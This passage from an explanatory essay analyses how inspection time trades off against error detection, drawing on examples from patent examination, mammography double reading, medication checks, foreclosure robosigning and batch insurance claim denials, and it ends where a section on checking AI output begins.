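Examiners also seemed to search less after promotion. Patents list earlier documents relevant to the invention, and the share added by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 2 to 5 percentage points between grades 7 and 14. Obviousness made up a smaller share of the reasons for rejection, as one would expect if examiners were short of time.

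A higher grant rate could mean that examiners miss more bad applications or that they wrongly reject fewer good ones. To tell the difference, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to also be granted in both places than those they granted at grade 7.

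That 7-point fall is an average over all the patents, so the extra patents must be much weaker than the rest. The unadjusted estimates roughly fit examiners granting 54 of every 100 applications at grade 7 and 73 at grade 14. At those rates, the extra 19 patents would have to be about 27 points less likely to succeed abroad than the other 54 to lower the average by 7 points. Some of the 19 may still be valid, since the foreign offices can make mistakes too.

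### Why promotions give better evidence about time

In audits and code reviews, difficult cases tend to get more time, so the effects of time and difficulty are hard to separate. The patent office sets an examiner's hours from a schedule before the examiner has seen the application. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promotion should not change the share of bad applications an examiner receives. Frakes and Wasserman tested whether promoted examiners received more applications from large organisations, or more that had already been filed abroad, and found little or no change at the grades that matter most.

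Following the same examiner also removes fixed differences in skill and leniency. Promotion is harder to separate from experience, because an examiner gains both over time. But examiners spend different numbers of years at each grade, especially the higher ones, which helps separate the two. Their grant rates jumped on promotion to grade 14 and then gradually declined, eventually by more than 5 percentage points. If experience simply made examiners more lenient, their grant rates should have kept rising.

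Promotion also changes how closely others supervise an examiner. At the second level of grade 13 she can sign some decisions alone, and at grade 14 she can sign all of them. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which bring no such authority, although supervisors may informally check those examiners less too. They also argue that an examiner who was merely slacking would have no particular reason to make fewer obviousness rejections. This is less convincing, because those rejections take the most work, so a lazy examiner would naturally avoid them. The later decline in grant rates after each promotion is better evidence, since supervisors are unlikely to relax their checks on promotion and then slowly tighten them again.

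Promotion also brings more pay, but examiners get rises within a grade too, and their grant rates don't jump when that happens. A more important limitation is that the schedule gives expected hours, not the hours worked. An examiner who works unpaid evenings to meet her quota loses less time than the schedule suggests. Examiners may also get faster with experience, which is presumably why the office gives them fewer hours. In both cases, an equally skilled examiner who really lost half her time might miss more than these estimates imply.

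The results are much less useful for working out the shape of the speed-accuracy curve, because the answer depends on the adjustment for experience. In the unadjusted figures, refusals fall almost in proportion when the hours are halved, from 46 to 27 per 100 applications. If every refusal is correct and examiners search at random, even grade 7 examiners would be finding less than half of what they could with unlimited time. With the adjustment, refusals fall only from about 40 to 30. On the same assumptions, grade 7 examiners would already be finding more than 80 per cent of what they could, so more time would help rather little.

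### More hours or a different kind of check

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as one at grade 7. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports their estimate that doubling examination time would cut the grant rate by 19 percentage points. That figure is probably too high for the office as a whole, since it matches the full gap in grant rates between grades 7 and 14 before any adjustment for experience.

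The case for giving examiners more time may be strongest for drug patents. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2023), Frakes and Wasserman found that the hours examiners currently get per application lead them to grant weak patents on secondary features of drugs.

*What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) also calls for closer scrutiny of important drug patents, but through a special process similar to the patent office's Central Reexamination Unit rather than more time for ordinary examiners. The better approach depends on why examiners grant weak patents. More hours should help if examiners fail to find an older document that makes the invention obvious, but if they find it and don't see its relevance, a specialist may catch more in the same time.

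## Double inspection compared with slower single inspection

An employer with money for twice as much checking can hire a second inspector or let the first one work half as fast. The usual case for the second inspector is a short calculation. If each of them catches 80 per cent of the defects, the first misses 20 in every 100, the second catches 16 of those 20, and only 4 get past both. If their detection probabilities are P₁ and P₂, together they catch

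P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

which is 96 per cent here. The formula assumes that the inspectors are independent, so the second is as likely to catch a defect that the first missed as any other defect. It also ignores what the first inspector could have found in the hours that the employer pays the second one for.

### Two inspectors or twice the time

In a random search with no ceiling on the detection rate, an inspector who spends time t on an item misses a defect with probability e^(−t/τ). Two independent inspectors both miss it with probability e^(−t/τ) × e^(−t/τ) = e^(−2t/τ), which is the same as the probability that one inspector misses it in time 2t. So if two inspectors each catch 80 per cent of defects and together catch 96 per cent, either could reach 96 per cent alone by taking twice as long.

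An inspector who searches systematically gains more from extra time than from a second inspector. If she has covered 80 per cent of the item when her time runs out, a quarter more time would let her finish and find every defect. If a colleague instead checked a randomly chosen 80 per cent, between them they would still miss 4 per cent of the defects. If both worked from left to right, he would cover the same 80 per cent and find nothing new.

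A detection ceiling favours the second inspector, because he may recognise a defect that the first looked at and dismissed. With a ceiling of a, the two arrangements find

one inspector for 2t: a(1 − e^(−2t/τ))

two inspectors for t each: 1 − [1 − a(1 − e^(−t/τ))]²

If a is 0.9 and t equals τ, each inspector alone finds 57 per cent of defects. One inspector with twice the time finds 78 per cent, and two independent inspectors find 81 per cent. In general, the advantage of adding a second inspector over doubling the first one's time is a(1 − a)(1 − e^(−t/τ))². It is less than half a percentage point if a is 0.9 and t is a quarter of τ, because inspectors this rushed miss most defects by never looking at them. It is largest, at 25 points, when inspectors have plenty of time but recognise only half of the defects they look at.

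Even the 3-point advantage in the example disappears if each inspector needs a little time before starting to look for defects. If τ is 6.6 seconds and every inspector needs one second to pick up the item and read its label, two inspectors spend that second twice, and both arrangements find about 76 per cent. A second reviewer adds much more time in code review, because a programmer may need an hour to understand a piece of code before she can find anything wrong with it.

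On the other hand, people may not make good use of extra time. When the chip inspectors took twice their normal time, their miss rate fell only from 23 to 18 per cent. A second inspector working at normal speed would have lowered the miss rate further if he caught more than about 22 per cent of the defective chips that the first inspector missed at normal speed.

### Misses in common

A second inspector often misses the same defects as the first, because some defects are hard for everybody. If each inspector misses a share m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a defect is

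m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, both inspectors miss 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 per cent, of the defects. The pair catches 88 per cent, instead of the 96 per cent it would catch if their misses were independent. Of every 100 defects, the first inspector misses 20, and the second finds only 8 of those.

In Danish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and discuss it if they disagree. In a study of 54,808 women by von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), *Screening mammography*, 578 had a cancer found at screening or within the next two years. The first reader flagged 65.6 per cent of these cancers and the second 61.6 per cent. If their misses were uncorrelated, at least one of them should have flagged 87 per cent. The published counts imply that together they flagged only 75 per cent, and that the second reader flagged 28 per cent of the cancers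 the first had missed. This gives a correlation between their misses, ρ, of about 0.5.

Some of the 144 cancers that neither reader flagged may have been invisible at the time and grown later, which would make the readers look more alike than they were. But the correlation would still be about 0.34 if half of the 144 had been invisible. The readers would be independent only if about 130 had been invisible.

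*Repeated Inspections*, a web page on the statistics of detection, warns against the independence formula but goes too far in concluding that repeated inspections won't improve detection. The Danish readers found 379 and 356 cancers separately, and 416 after discussion. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in laboratory searches for rare targets, Wolfe's team found that two people together missed about as many targets as the better of the two alone.

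Correlated misses reduce the value of a second inspector, but they don't in themselves make slower single inspection better. If two inspectors tend to miss the same hairline cracks because these take a long time to find, two random searches are still as likely to find a given crack as one search of twice the length. If neither inspector can recognise a defect, giving the first one more time won't help either. When two inspectors with a ceiling of 0.9 fail to recognise the same tenth of the defects, together they find 78 per cent at t = τ, the same as one inspector with twice the time.

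The case for a second person is therefore strongest when people judge the same item differently. PNNL, an American national laboratory, describes research in which radiologists disagreed with each other on 30 per cent of cases and with their own earlier readings on 20 per cent. This suggests that even a second reading by the same person can serve partly as a second opinion. The chip inspectors, by contrast, repeated 97 per cent of their own decisions, so having them inspect the same chips again would have caught few of their misses.

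### Blind and informed second checks

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.12 million women screened in England to compare blind second readers of mammograms, who do not know the first reader's decision, with informed ones, who do. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, a blind second reader agreed in 69.8 per cent of cases and an informed one in 74.7 per cent. When the first reader had passed the mammogram, second readers recalled 2.3 per cent of the women whether or not they knew the first reader's decision.

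Informed second readers seem to have copied some recalls without becoming more likely to miss a cancer, since cancer detection was similar under both arrangements. But screening centres mostly chose one arrangement or the other, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, so the centres probably differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which blind double reading detected 83 per cent of cancers and informed double reading 76 per cent, with more biopsies of harmless tissue in the blind group. Unlike English readers, the Dutch readers did not send their disagreements to a third person, which may partly explain the different result.

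Second readers may defer more to first readers who have more experience than they do. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations in Scotland, where second readers could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Pairs who agreed more did not detect fewer cancers, but some pairs had read only a hundred or so examinations and detection rates ranged from 0 to 31 per 1,000, so a modest loss in detection could easily have gone unnoticed.

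The first inspector may also rely on the second. If both take less care because somebody else is checking, and each catches 55 per cent of defects instead of 80, together they catch about 80 per cent, assuming their misses are independent. One careful inspector would catch as many alone. Studies of double reading can't easily detect this, because their figure for "single reading" comes from a radiologist who knows that a colleague will read the same mammogram.

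### Whose report counts

Two inspectors need a rule for items on which they disagree. Under a union rule, they reject an item if either of them reports it. A stricter rule rejects it only if both do. A third inspector can also decide, or the first two can discuss the item until they agree.

The table again uses the batch of 1,000 items with 20 defects. Each inspector independently catches 80 per cent of the defects and rejects 2 per cent of the good items.

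| Rule | Defects caught | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 16 | 20 |
| Either report is enough | 19.2 | 39 |
| Both must report | 12.8 | 0.4 |
| Third inspector settles disagreements | 17.9 | 1.2 |

The union rule catches the most defects but doubles the false alarms. It still works better than asking one inspector to reject items on weaker evidence, since with her d′ of 2.9 she would have to reject about 124 good items to catch 19.2 defects. The third inspector in the last row sees only about 45 items, so that rule needs little more labour than the two-inspector rules.

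*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) used a mathematical model and found that the way two inspectors' reports were combined changed overall performance by only 5 to 10 per cent. The differences in the table are much larger, probably because the rewards and penalties in the model were first optimized for each inspector. An inspector whose report alone is enough to reject an item can require stronger evidence before reporting it than one who needs a colleague to agree.

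Results from breast screening show the drawbacks of different rules in practice. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch examinations in which neither reader saw the other's opinion and a union rule applied. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covers 106,093 earlier examinations from the same part of the country, in which the second reader could see the first opinion but tried not to look before deciding.

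| Study and rule | Cancers detected, first reader | Cancers detected, two readers | False alarms per 1,000 women, first reader | False alarms per 1,000 women, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues, consensus | 66% | 72% | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| Coolen and colleagues, either report | 71% | 81% | 23.4 | 28.7 |
| Duijm and colleagues, consensus | 64% | 69% | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Duijm and colleagues, either report | 64% | 69% | 7.8 | 8.9 |

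In Coolen and colleagues' study, the second reader found 82 of the roughly 250 cancers that the first had missed, but also raised 530 more false alarms, or about 6.5 per extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader. Most of the extra cancers were small, and some might never have harmed the woman. But the reading was cheap, since radiologists accounted for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of each examination.

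Pairs of Danish readers raised fewer false alarms than the first reader alone, which neither rule in the Dutch studies achieved. In their discussions, they kept 115 of the cancers that only one of them had flagged and dismissed 18, which lowered detection by about 3 percentage points. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, describe one screening unit where, over two years, readers discussed 815 women on whom they had disagreed, recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers. A union rule would have recalled the other 503 as well.

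Duijm and colleagues found almost no difference between the consensus and union rules. A union rule would have produced 25 more referrals and 2 more detected cancers than consensus. The difference was small partly because their consensus rule was lenient. The radiologists referred a woman if either of them still wanted to after the discussion.

Detection rose more when the extra readers had a different background. Pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, also read every mammogram, and the radiologists did not know their opinion. Under a union rule, one radiologist and a pair of radiographers would have detected 75 per cent of the cancers, compared with 69 per cent for two radiologists. The mixed group would have referred about 600 more women to find about 50 more cancers, so part of the gain came from a lower criterion for referral, and part may have come from having a third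 reader.

These studies are good evidence that a second reader finds more cancers. None of them gave a single radiologist twice as long, so they are not good evidence that hiring a second reader is better than slowing the first one down.

### Reinspection after the first check

In a screening programme, both readers see every mammogram, but in a factory the second inspector often sees only the items that the first has passed, so most of the defects are already gone. In the batch of 1,000 items, the second inspector sees 964 items containing 4 defects, so the prevalence is 0.4 per cent rather than 2 per cent.

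*Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) says reinspection is limited because people detect a smaller share of the defects at each successive stage. If the rarity of defects lowers the second inspector's detection rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the pair catches 92 per cent of the defects instead of 96. Leaving the rejected items in the batch would keep the prevalence at 2 per cent and add only 36 items to the second inspector's work.

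An employer could save labour by sending only the doubtful items to a second inspector. See tested this with inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. According to her plan, each inspector first learned to judge small foil tabs with 90 per cent accuracy, then examined 100 tabs, at about a minute each, and gave a confidence rating for every decision. Each inspector then examined 40 tabs that a previous inspector had judged with low or medium confidence.

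See found in the final results that the second look was neither effective nor efficient, although early observations had suggested it might improve accuracy. One likely reason is that inspectors were confident about many of their misses, so those tabs never reached a second person. A second inspector can also undo correct decisions. Suppose the first inspector rejects 85 of 100 defective parts, but is unsure about 25 of those and about only 5 of the 15 she misses. If a second inspector with the same 85 per cent hit rate decides the doubtful cases, he catches about 4 of the 5 misses but passes about 4 of the 25 parts she had rightly rejected. The total caught stays at about 85, and the employer has paid for 30 more inspections, not counting any of good parts.

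*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* comes closer to an equal-labour test. Under double screening, two students searched each image for a target, which appeared in 4 per cent of images, and a reviewer settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one student searched each image. The saved viewings were used for catch trials, extra images that always contained a target, which raised the prevalence to 44 per cent. Reviewers then checked whatever the student reported.

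In the first experiment, students searched for a letter T. Those given catch trials took 22.8 seconds to answer "absent", compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. They probably found more targets, but with more false alarms. In the second experiment, where fuzzy discs imitated tumours, students given catch trials were no slower to answer "absent" than those under double screening. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 per cent, and sensitivity stayed about the same. Each experiment had only seven pairs of students, so the results are a weak guide to how radiologists would perform. They suggest that one person can match the hit rate of two, if the employer can tolerate the extra false alarms.

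One of the two inspectors can also be a machine. Sylla (2002), in *Experimental investigation of human and machine-vision arrangements in inspection tasks*, tested ways of arranging people and machines, and See and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which combinations of people, sensors and computers typically outperformed any one of them. A machine may miss different defects from a person, which would lower the correlation between their errors. In a British-style comparison of 28,204 women, reviewed in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, one reader with software that marked suspicious areas detected 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers detected 7.06. The reader with software recalled 3.9 per cent of the women, and the two readers recalled 3.4 per cent. The readers were very experienced and the software dates from 2006 or 2007, so the exact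 figures are a poor guide to newer systems.

### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. If the second nurse had independently caught 80 per cent of the remaining errors, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6. It actually fell by 29 per cent, and the researchers doubted that this mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar benefit, a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses.

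Staff often do little of the second check. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff typically carried out one of the seven parts of the double check. The most common was checking the dose, which 48 per cent did. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the causes. It also distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse mainly confirms what the first has told her.

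*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although nurses could have caught them when they double-checked the medicine. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In the other 15 they presumably never checked that step. A slower check might have helped with those 15. The 14 look more like failures to recognise the error, and having a nurse work out the dose afresh may help more with those than allowing more time for the check.

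A systematic review cited in the intensive-care paper found too little evidence to say whether double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites what seems to be the same review as evidence that double-checking is ineffective. That conclusion is too strong, because most of the reviewed studies did not establish whether the second nurse had checked independently.

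## How firms choose inspection speed when others bear the cost of misses

Adding a second inspector or slowing down the first costs an employer money, and at some point the extra defects caught are no longer worth the expense. Drury gave a method for finding that point in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy*, and noted that the best speed also determines how many inspectors a factory needs. Ordinary time studies are a poor way to set the speed because they measure how long inspectors take but not what they would have found with more time. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* instead starts from a model of random search, and *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) starts from a model of systematic search.

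### Balancing time against misses

The simplest case is a random search with no detection ceiling and at most one defect per item. If w is the cost of a second of the inspector's time and C is the cost of a miss, each item costs

wt + qCe^(−t/τ)

The first term is the cost of checking. The second is the chance that the item has a defect and the inspector misses it, multiplied by the cost of a miss. An extra second reduces the second term by about (qC/τ)e^(−t/τ), so it is worth paying for until this saving falls to w. At that point

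miss rate = e^(−t/τ) = wτ/qC

t* = τ ln(qC/wτ)

where t* is the best time per item. Suppose an inspector costs $0.01 a second ($36 an hour), τ is 10 seconds, 2 per cent of items are defective and each miss costs $100. The best time is 30 seconds, which gives a miss rate of 5 per cent and an output of 120 items an hour. Each item then costs 30 cents to check and 10 cents in misses, compared with $2 in misses if nobody checks. A factory that makes 10,000 items a day would need 11 inspectors working eight-hour shifts.

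*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) traces this rule to Koopman's work in the 1940s and 1950s on dividing a limited search effort among the places where a target might be. No such simple formula exists for several kinds of fault, and the 1992 model finds the best speed numerically.

In a systematic search, by contrast, detection rises in a straight line until the search is complete at t = τ, so in the example each second of searching saves 20 cents in misses and costs 1 cent. The inspector should therefore either search the whole item, which takes 10 seconds, or not search it at all. The 1995 paper treats the two models as upper and lower bounds on what real inspectors achieve.

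Inspectors do not reliably find the best inspection time on their own. In Drury and Chi's *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search* (1995), ten students inspected printed circuit boards under different defect rates and costs, and they searched systematically. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people did a task that combined search with decision. They adjusted their criterion to the defect rate and the costs, and stopped after a whole number of scans, much as in the model's optimal policy. But they often used simpler rules, such as always stopping after one scan or rejecting everything that looked suspect.

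Lijo gave an AI system a similar choice. It could look up any of nine figures in a draft, at a stated 3 minutes each, and every error it let through wasted 10 hours. In 96 per cent of reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all nine, and it switched between the two close to the error rate above which a full check saves more time than it takes.

### The same escape rate at every prevalence

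At the best speed the escape rate is q × wτ/qC, and q cancels out:

escape rate = wτ/C

In the example it is 0.1 per cent, however common the defects are, as long as checking is worthwhile at all.

| Prevalence | Best time per item | Items per hour | Miss rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 s | 78 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 30 s | 120 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 7 s | 520 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | no check | – | 100% | 0.05% |

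If the factory cuts its defect rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the firm should check items more than four times as fast, and its customers will receive as many defective items as before. Lower prevalence shortens the best inspection time but leaves the escape rate unchanged, until prevalence falls below wτ/C and checking no longer pays. Customers gain more if the check gets easier. Halving τ, perhaps with better lighting, halves the escape rate and also cuts the best inspection time from 30 to 18 seconds.

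A detection ceiling weakens this result. With a ceiling of a, the escape rate becomes wτ/C + q(1 − a), because the inspector misses unrecognisable defects at any speed. If a is 0.9, cutting the prevalence q from 2 to 0.2 per cent lowers the escape rate from 0.3 to 0.12 per cent, so customers do benefit.

Lijo also tried other assumptions. When the checker stops at the first defect, the escape rate falls slightly as prevalence rises, from 0.84 per cent at a prevalence of 2 per cent to 0.60 per cent at 30 per cent. When the detection curve isn't exponential, the escape rate also changes with prevalence.

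People don't necessarily keep the escape rate constant. When Wolfe's team made targets rarer, the escape rate fell sharply. A firm with these costs should choose a constant rate, but it will get one only if somebody sets the inspection speed accordingly.

### When the firm bears only part of the loss

So far the firm has paid for every miss. If it bears only a share s of the loss and customers or strangers bear the rest, a miss costs it sC instead of C, and it will choose

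miss rate = wτ/sqC

t* = τ ln(sqC/wτ)

The miss rate is divided by s, and the time per item falls by τ ln(1/s).

| Share borne by the firm | Time per item | Items per hour | Miss rate | Cost to the firm, per item | Cost to others, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 120 | 5% | $0.40 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 23 s | 156 | 10% | $0.33 | $0.10 |
| 0.1 | 7 s | 520 | 50% | $0.17 | $0.90 |
| 0.05 | no check | – | 100% | $0.10 | $1.90 |

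A firm that bears a tenth of the loss saves 14 cents an item by checking for 7 seconds instead of 30, but this costs everyone else 81 cents. A firm that bears a twentieth of the loss does best by not checking at all. Mistaken trust in a machine can also do harm, because a checker who bears the full loss but believes errors are a tenth as common as they are would choose 7 seconds too.

A firm that searches systematically and bears a tenth of the loss from misses would still search every item completely, because each second of searching costs it 1 cent and saves it 2 cents in losses. If its share fell below a twentieth, it would not search at all.

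Fast inspection does not by itself show that a firm is careless. A firm that passes on the loss from misses and spends seven seconds per item is inspecting at the same speed that is right for a firm that bears the whole loss and has a prevalence of 0.2 per cent. Telling them apart requires measuring the escape rate, which is 1 per cent for the firm that passes on the loss and 0.1 per cent for the other.

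### What makes a firm pay for its misses

The average share of the loss that the firm pays, s, depends on the chance that somebody notices a miss, the chance that they trace it to the firm, and how much of the loss the firm then pays. If people notice half of the misses and trace half of those, and the firm pays 40 per cent of the loss from each traced miss, s is 0.1.

Courts can make up for undiscovered misses by awarding more than the loss. If one miss in ten comes to light, the firm in the example would have to pay $1,000 for each discovered miss to face the full cost. But a court seldom knows what fraction of misses came to light, the firm may not have the money, and few people sue over $100. Harm that appears years later, or that has several possible causes, is also hard to trace to an inspector.

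A business customer can inspect what it buys. Suppose it tests 50 items from each delivery and returns the whole delivery if it finds a defect. With perfect testing, it would return about 40 per cent of deliveries if 1 per cent of the items delivered were defective, and about 5 per cent if 0.1 per cent were. This could make a miss very expensive for the supplier, but only if the buyer can recognise the defect.

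Reputation needs customers who can learn the escape rate and go elsewhere. Someone whose employer chose the health insurer can do neither easily.

All of these fail when nobody notices the miss. According to PBS, American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. Many of the denials were presumably correct, but a wrong one that nobody challenges costs the insurer almost nothing. In such cases a regulator may do better to penalise the firm for skipping the check, since records of working time are easier to find than missed errors. But as with forced delays in the laboratory, inspectors may not use the extra time to search.

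### What quotas reward

Inspectors' own incentives depend on what their manager can observe. The manager can count the items checked each day but may never learn how many misses occurred, so a quota or bonus usually rewards speed.

If the inspector in the example earns 10 cents per item, she makes $12 an hour at 30 seconds per item and $52 at 7 seconds. To make the slower speed pay just as well, her employer would have to deduct about $8 for every miss, or about $790 for each miss found if only one in a hundred is found. No one would accept a job with such deductions. Pharmacists' waiting-time targets and auditors' filing deadlines also favor speed, because a late result is obvious at once.

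Planting known errors in the work can correct some of this problem. With 20 planted errors, a manager can tell a miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 50 per cent, because the careful inspector will miss about one and the hurried inspector about ten. Telling 5 per cent from 10 per cent takes about 150 to 200. Planting errors helps only if the employer wants to know the miss rate, and an employer that bears little of the cost of misses (a low s) has little reason to.

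### Mass-signed foreclosure affidavits

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to take a home from a borrower who had stopped paying. An employee of the lender typically swore an affidavit about the mortgage and the debt. Courts routinely decided these cases on the documents without a trial, so the employee could easily be the last person able to catch an error.

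In 2010, reports emerged that employees of mortgage servicers were "robosigning", or signing foreclosure affidavits without checking the facts. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose housing agency had insured many of the loans, investigated the five largest servicers. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), some Wells Fargo employees signed up to 600 documents a day. At that rate, an employee who did nothing else for eight hours had 48 seconds for each document. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly.

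The signers told managers that they could not handle the workload. In March 2008 the bank responded by cutting the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Signers received the day's affidavits at 9 a.m. and had to return them by noon, and an email encouraged them to set aside 30 minutes for signing. They often had more than 100 to sign, which left less than 18 seconds for each if they took 30 minutes.

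One mid-level manager began a two-week trial in which her staff read and verified every affidavit, to show how many people the work needed. Affidavits piled up within days, and senior managers told her to stop. The trial would have measured t, which the bank needed to choose a sensible speed.

Bank of America had a written standard of 49 affidavits an hour, or 73 seconds each, and used it in performance reviews, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). A notary said his target was 75 to 80 documents an hour. The bank did not measure how well staff detected errors, and quality-control staff testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible.

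Investigators found errors in the documents they checked, but they checked few. Seven Bank of America affidavits stated the sum owed. In all seven, the unpaid principal was consistent with the bank's insurance claim, but some misstated the interest by $16 to $470. At JPMorgan Chase, investigators examined 36 foreclosures and found records of the amount owed in only four, and three of those records were inaccurate, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*. These samples are far too small to show how many people wrongly lost their homes.

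Bank of America halted its court foreclosures in October 2010. Later that month it said it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits anyway. Citi, whose employees signed 60 to 200 documents a day, told American Banker that it had voluntarily begun improving its process in 2009. JPMorgan declined to comment. Wells Fargo started training its signers in October 2010, after the investigation began.

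In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a proposed $25 billion settlement with the five companies, which suggests that liability can eventually become very large even when nobody has counted the misses. The affidavits made liability easier to establish because investigators could prove, without finding a single wrong figure, that employees had sworn to personal knowledge they didn't have. But the settlement came almost four years after Wells Fargo shortened its deadlines, too late to influence the speed it chose in 2008.

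### Batch denial of insurance claims

Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software called PxDx to compare the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on an approved list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

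The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, and one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal. If Cigna pays for a wrong denial only when the patient appeals, its share of the cost, s, is at most about 0.05, not counting any fines or damage to its reputation.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) said the process speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a fuller reply, Cigna said the process covers about 50 tests and procedures and that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through the software. It added that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, that most patients face no extra cost, and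 that the savings go to its clients.

The 94 per cent figure describes how the software sorts claims. It doesn't measure how many of the remaining 6 per cent deserved payment, which a doctor's check would be meant to establish. Cigna has a stronger defence of the rules themselves. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* notes that Medicare, the public insurance programme, also has rules about which diagnoses justify which tests, and that ProPublica's report left out much of the clinical detail in its main example. In that case, however, an independent reviewer decided that the patient's vitamin D test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

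The appeal figures don't measure how often the denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee that questioned Cigna pointed to its Medicare plans, where patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. But those refusals went through a different process, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

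Patients also sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend, but let part of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains that the surviving claims rest on a promise that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. As with the affidavits, the patients got further by challenging the lack of a check than by proving individual errors.

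The court has not yet decided whether Cigna did anything wrong. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October as the deadline for the patients' request to proceed as a class.

### Where fast checking is the better choice

A firm that bears every loss should still check quickly if misses are cheap. If a miss costs $10 instead of $100, the best inspection time in the example is 7 seconds, which lets half of the defects through. If a miss costs $5 or less, the firm should not check at all. Missing an error may well cost this little if a later test will catch it.

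A firm can choose between two inspection speeds without knowing the exact cost of a miss. Lijo suggests calculating the break-even cost, above which a miss is too expensive to justify the time saved. Checking each item for 7 seconds instead of 30 saves 23 cents per item but lets through nine more defects per 1,000 items, so the faster check is better if a miss costs less than about $26, counting the losses of everyone affected.

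Cigna's claims show why this count matters. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. Suppose a review costs $200, the test costs $350 and 20 per cent of the flagged claims deserve payment. Denying them all without review costs patients or their doctors an average of $70 a claim in wrong denials, while paying them all costs the insurer or its clients an average of $280 a claim in unnecessary tests. Automatic denial therefore has the lowest total cost, at least if a wrong denial does no harm beyond the bill. If 80 per cent of the claims deserved payment, the two averages would be swapped and paying them all would be cheapest. An insurer that bears little of the cost of wrong denials has no strong reason to find out what share of the claims deserve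 payment.

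## What changes when people check AI output

People increasingly check text, program code and analyses that AI systems have written, often large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. As in ordinary inspection, a checker takes one draft after another and either finds a fault or passes it. But the curve P(t) = a(1 − e^(−t/τ)) comes from research on things like castings, chips and oranges, and it depends on assumptions that are each weaker for AI drafts. The first is that inspectors know what kinds of defect to look for. The others are that defects turn up at a fairly steady rate, that they are visible in the item itself, that finding one tells the inspector little about the next item, and that inspectors have no particular faith in the machine that made the item.

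### Errors without a typical appearance

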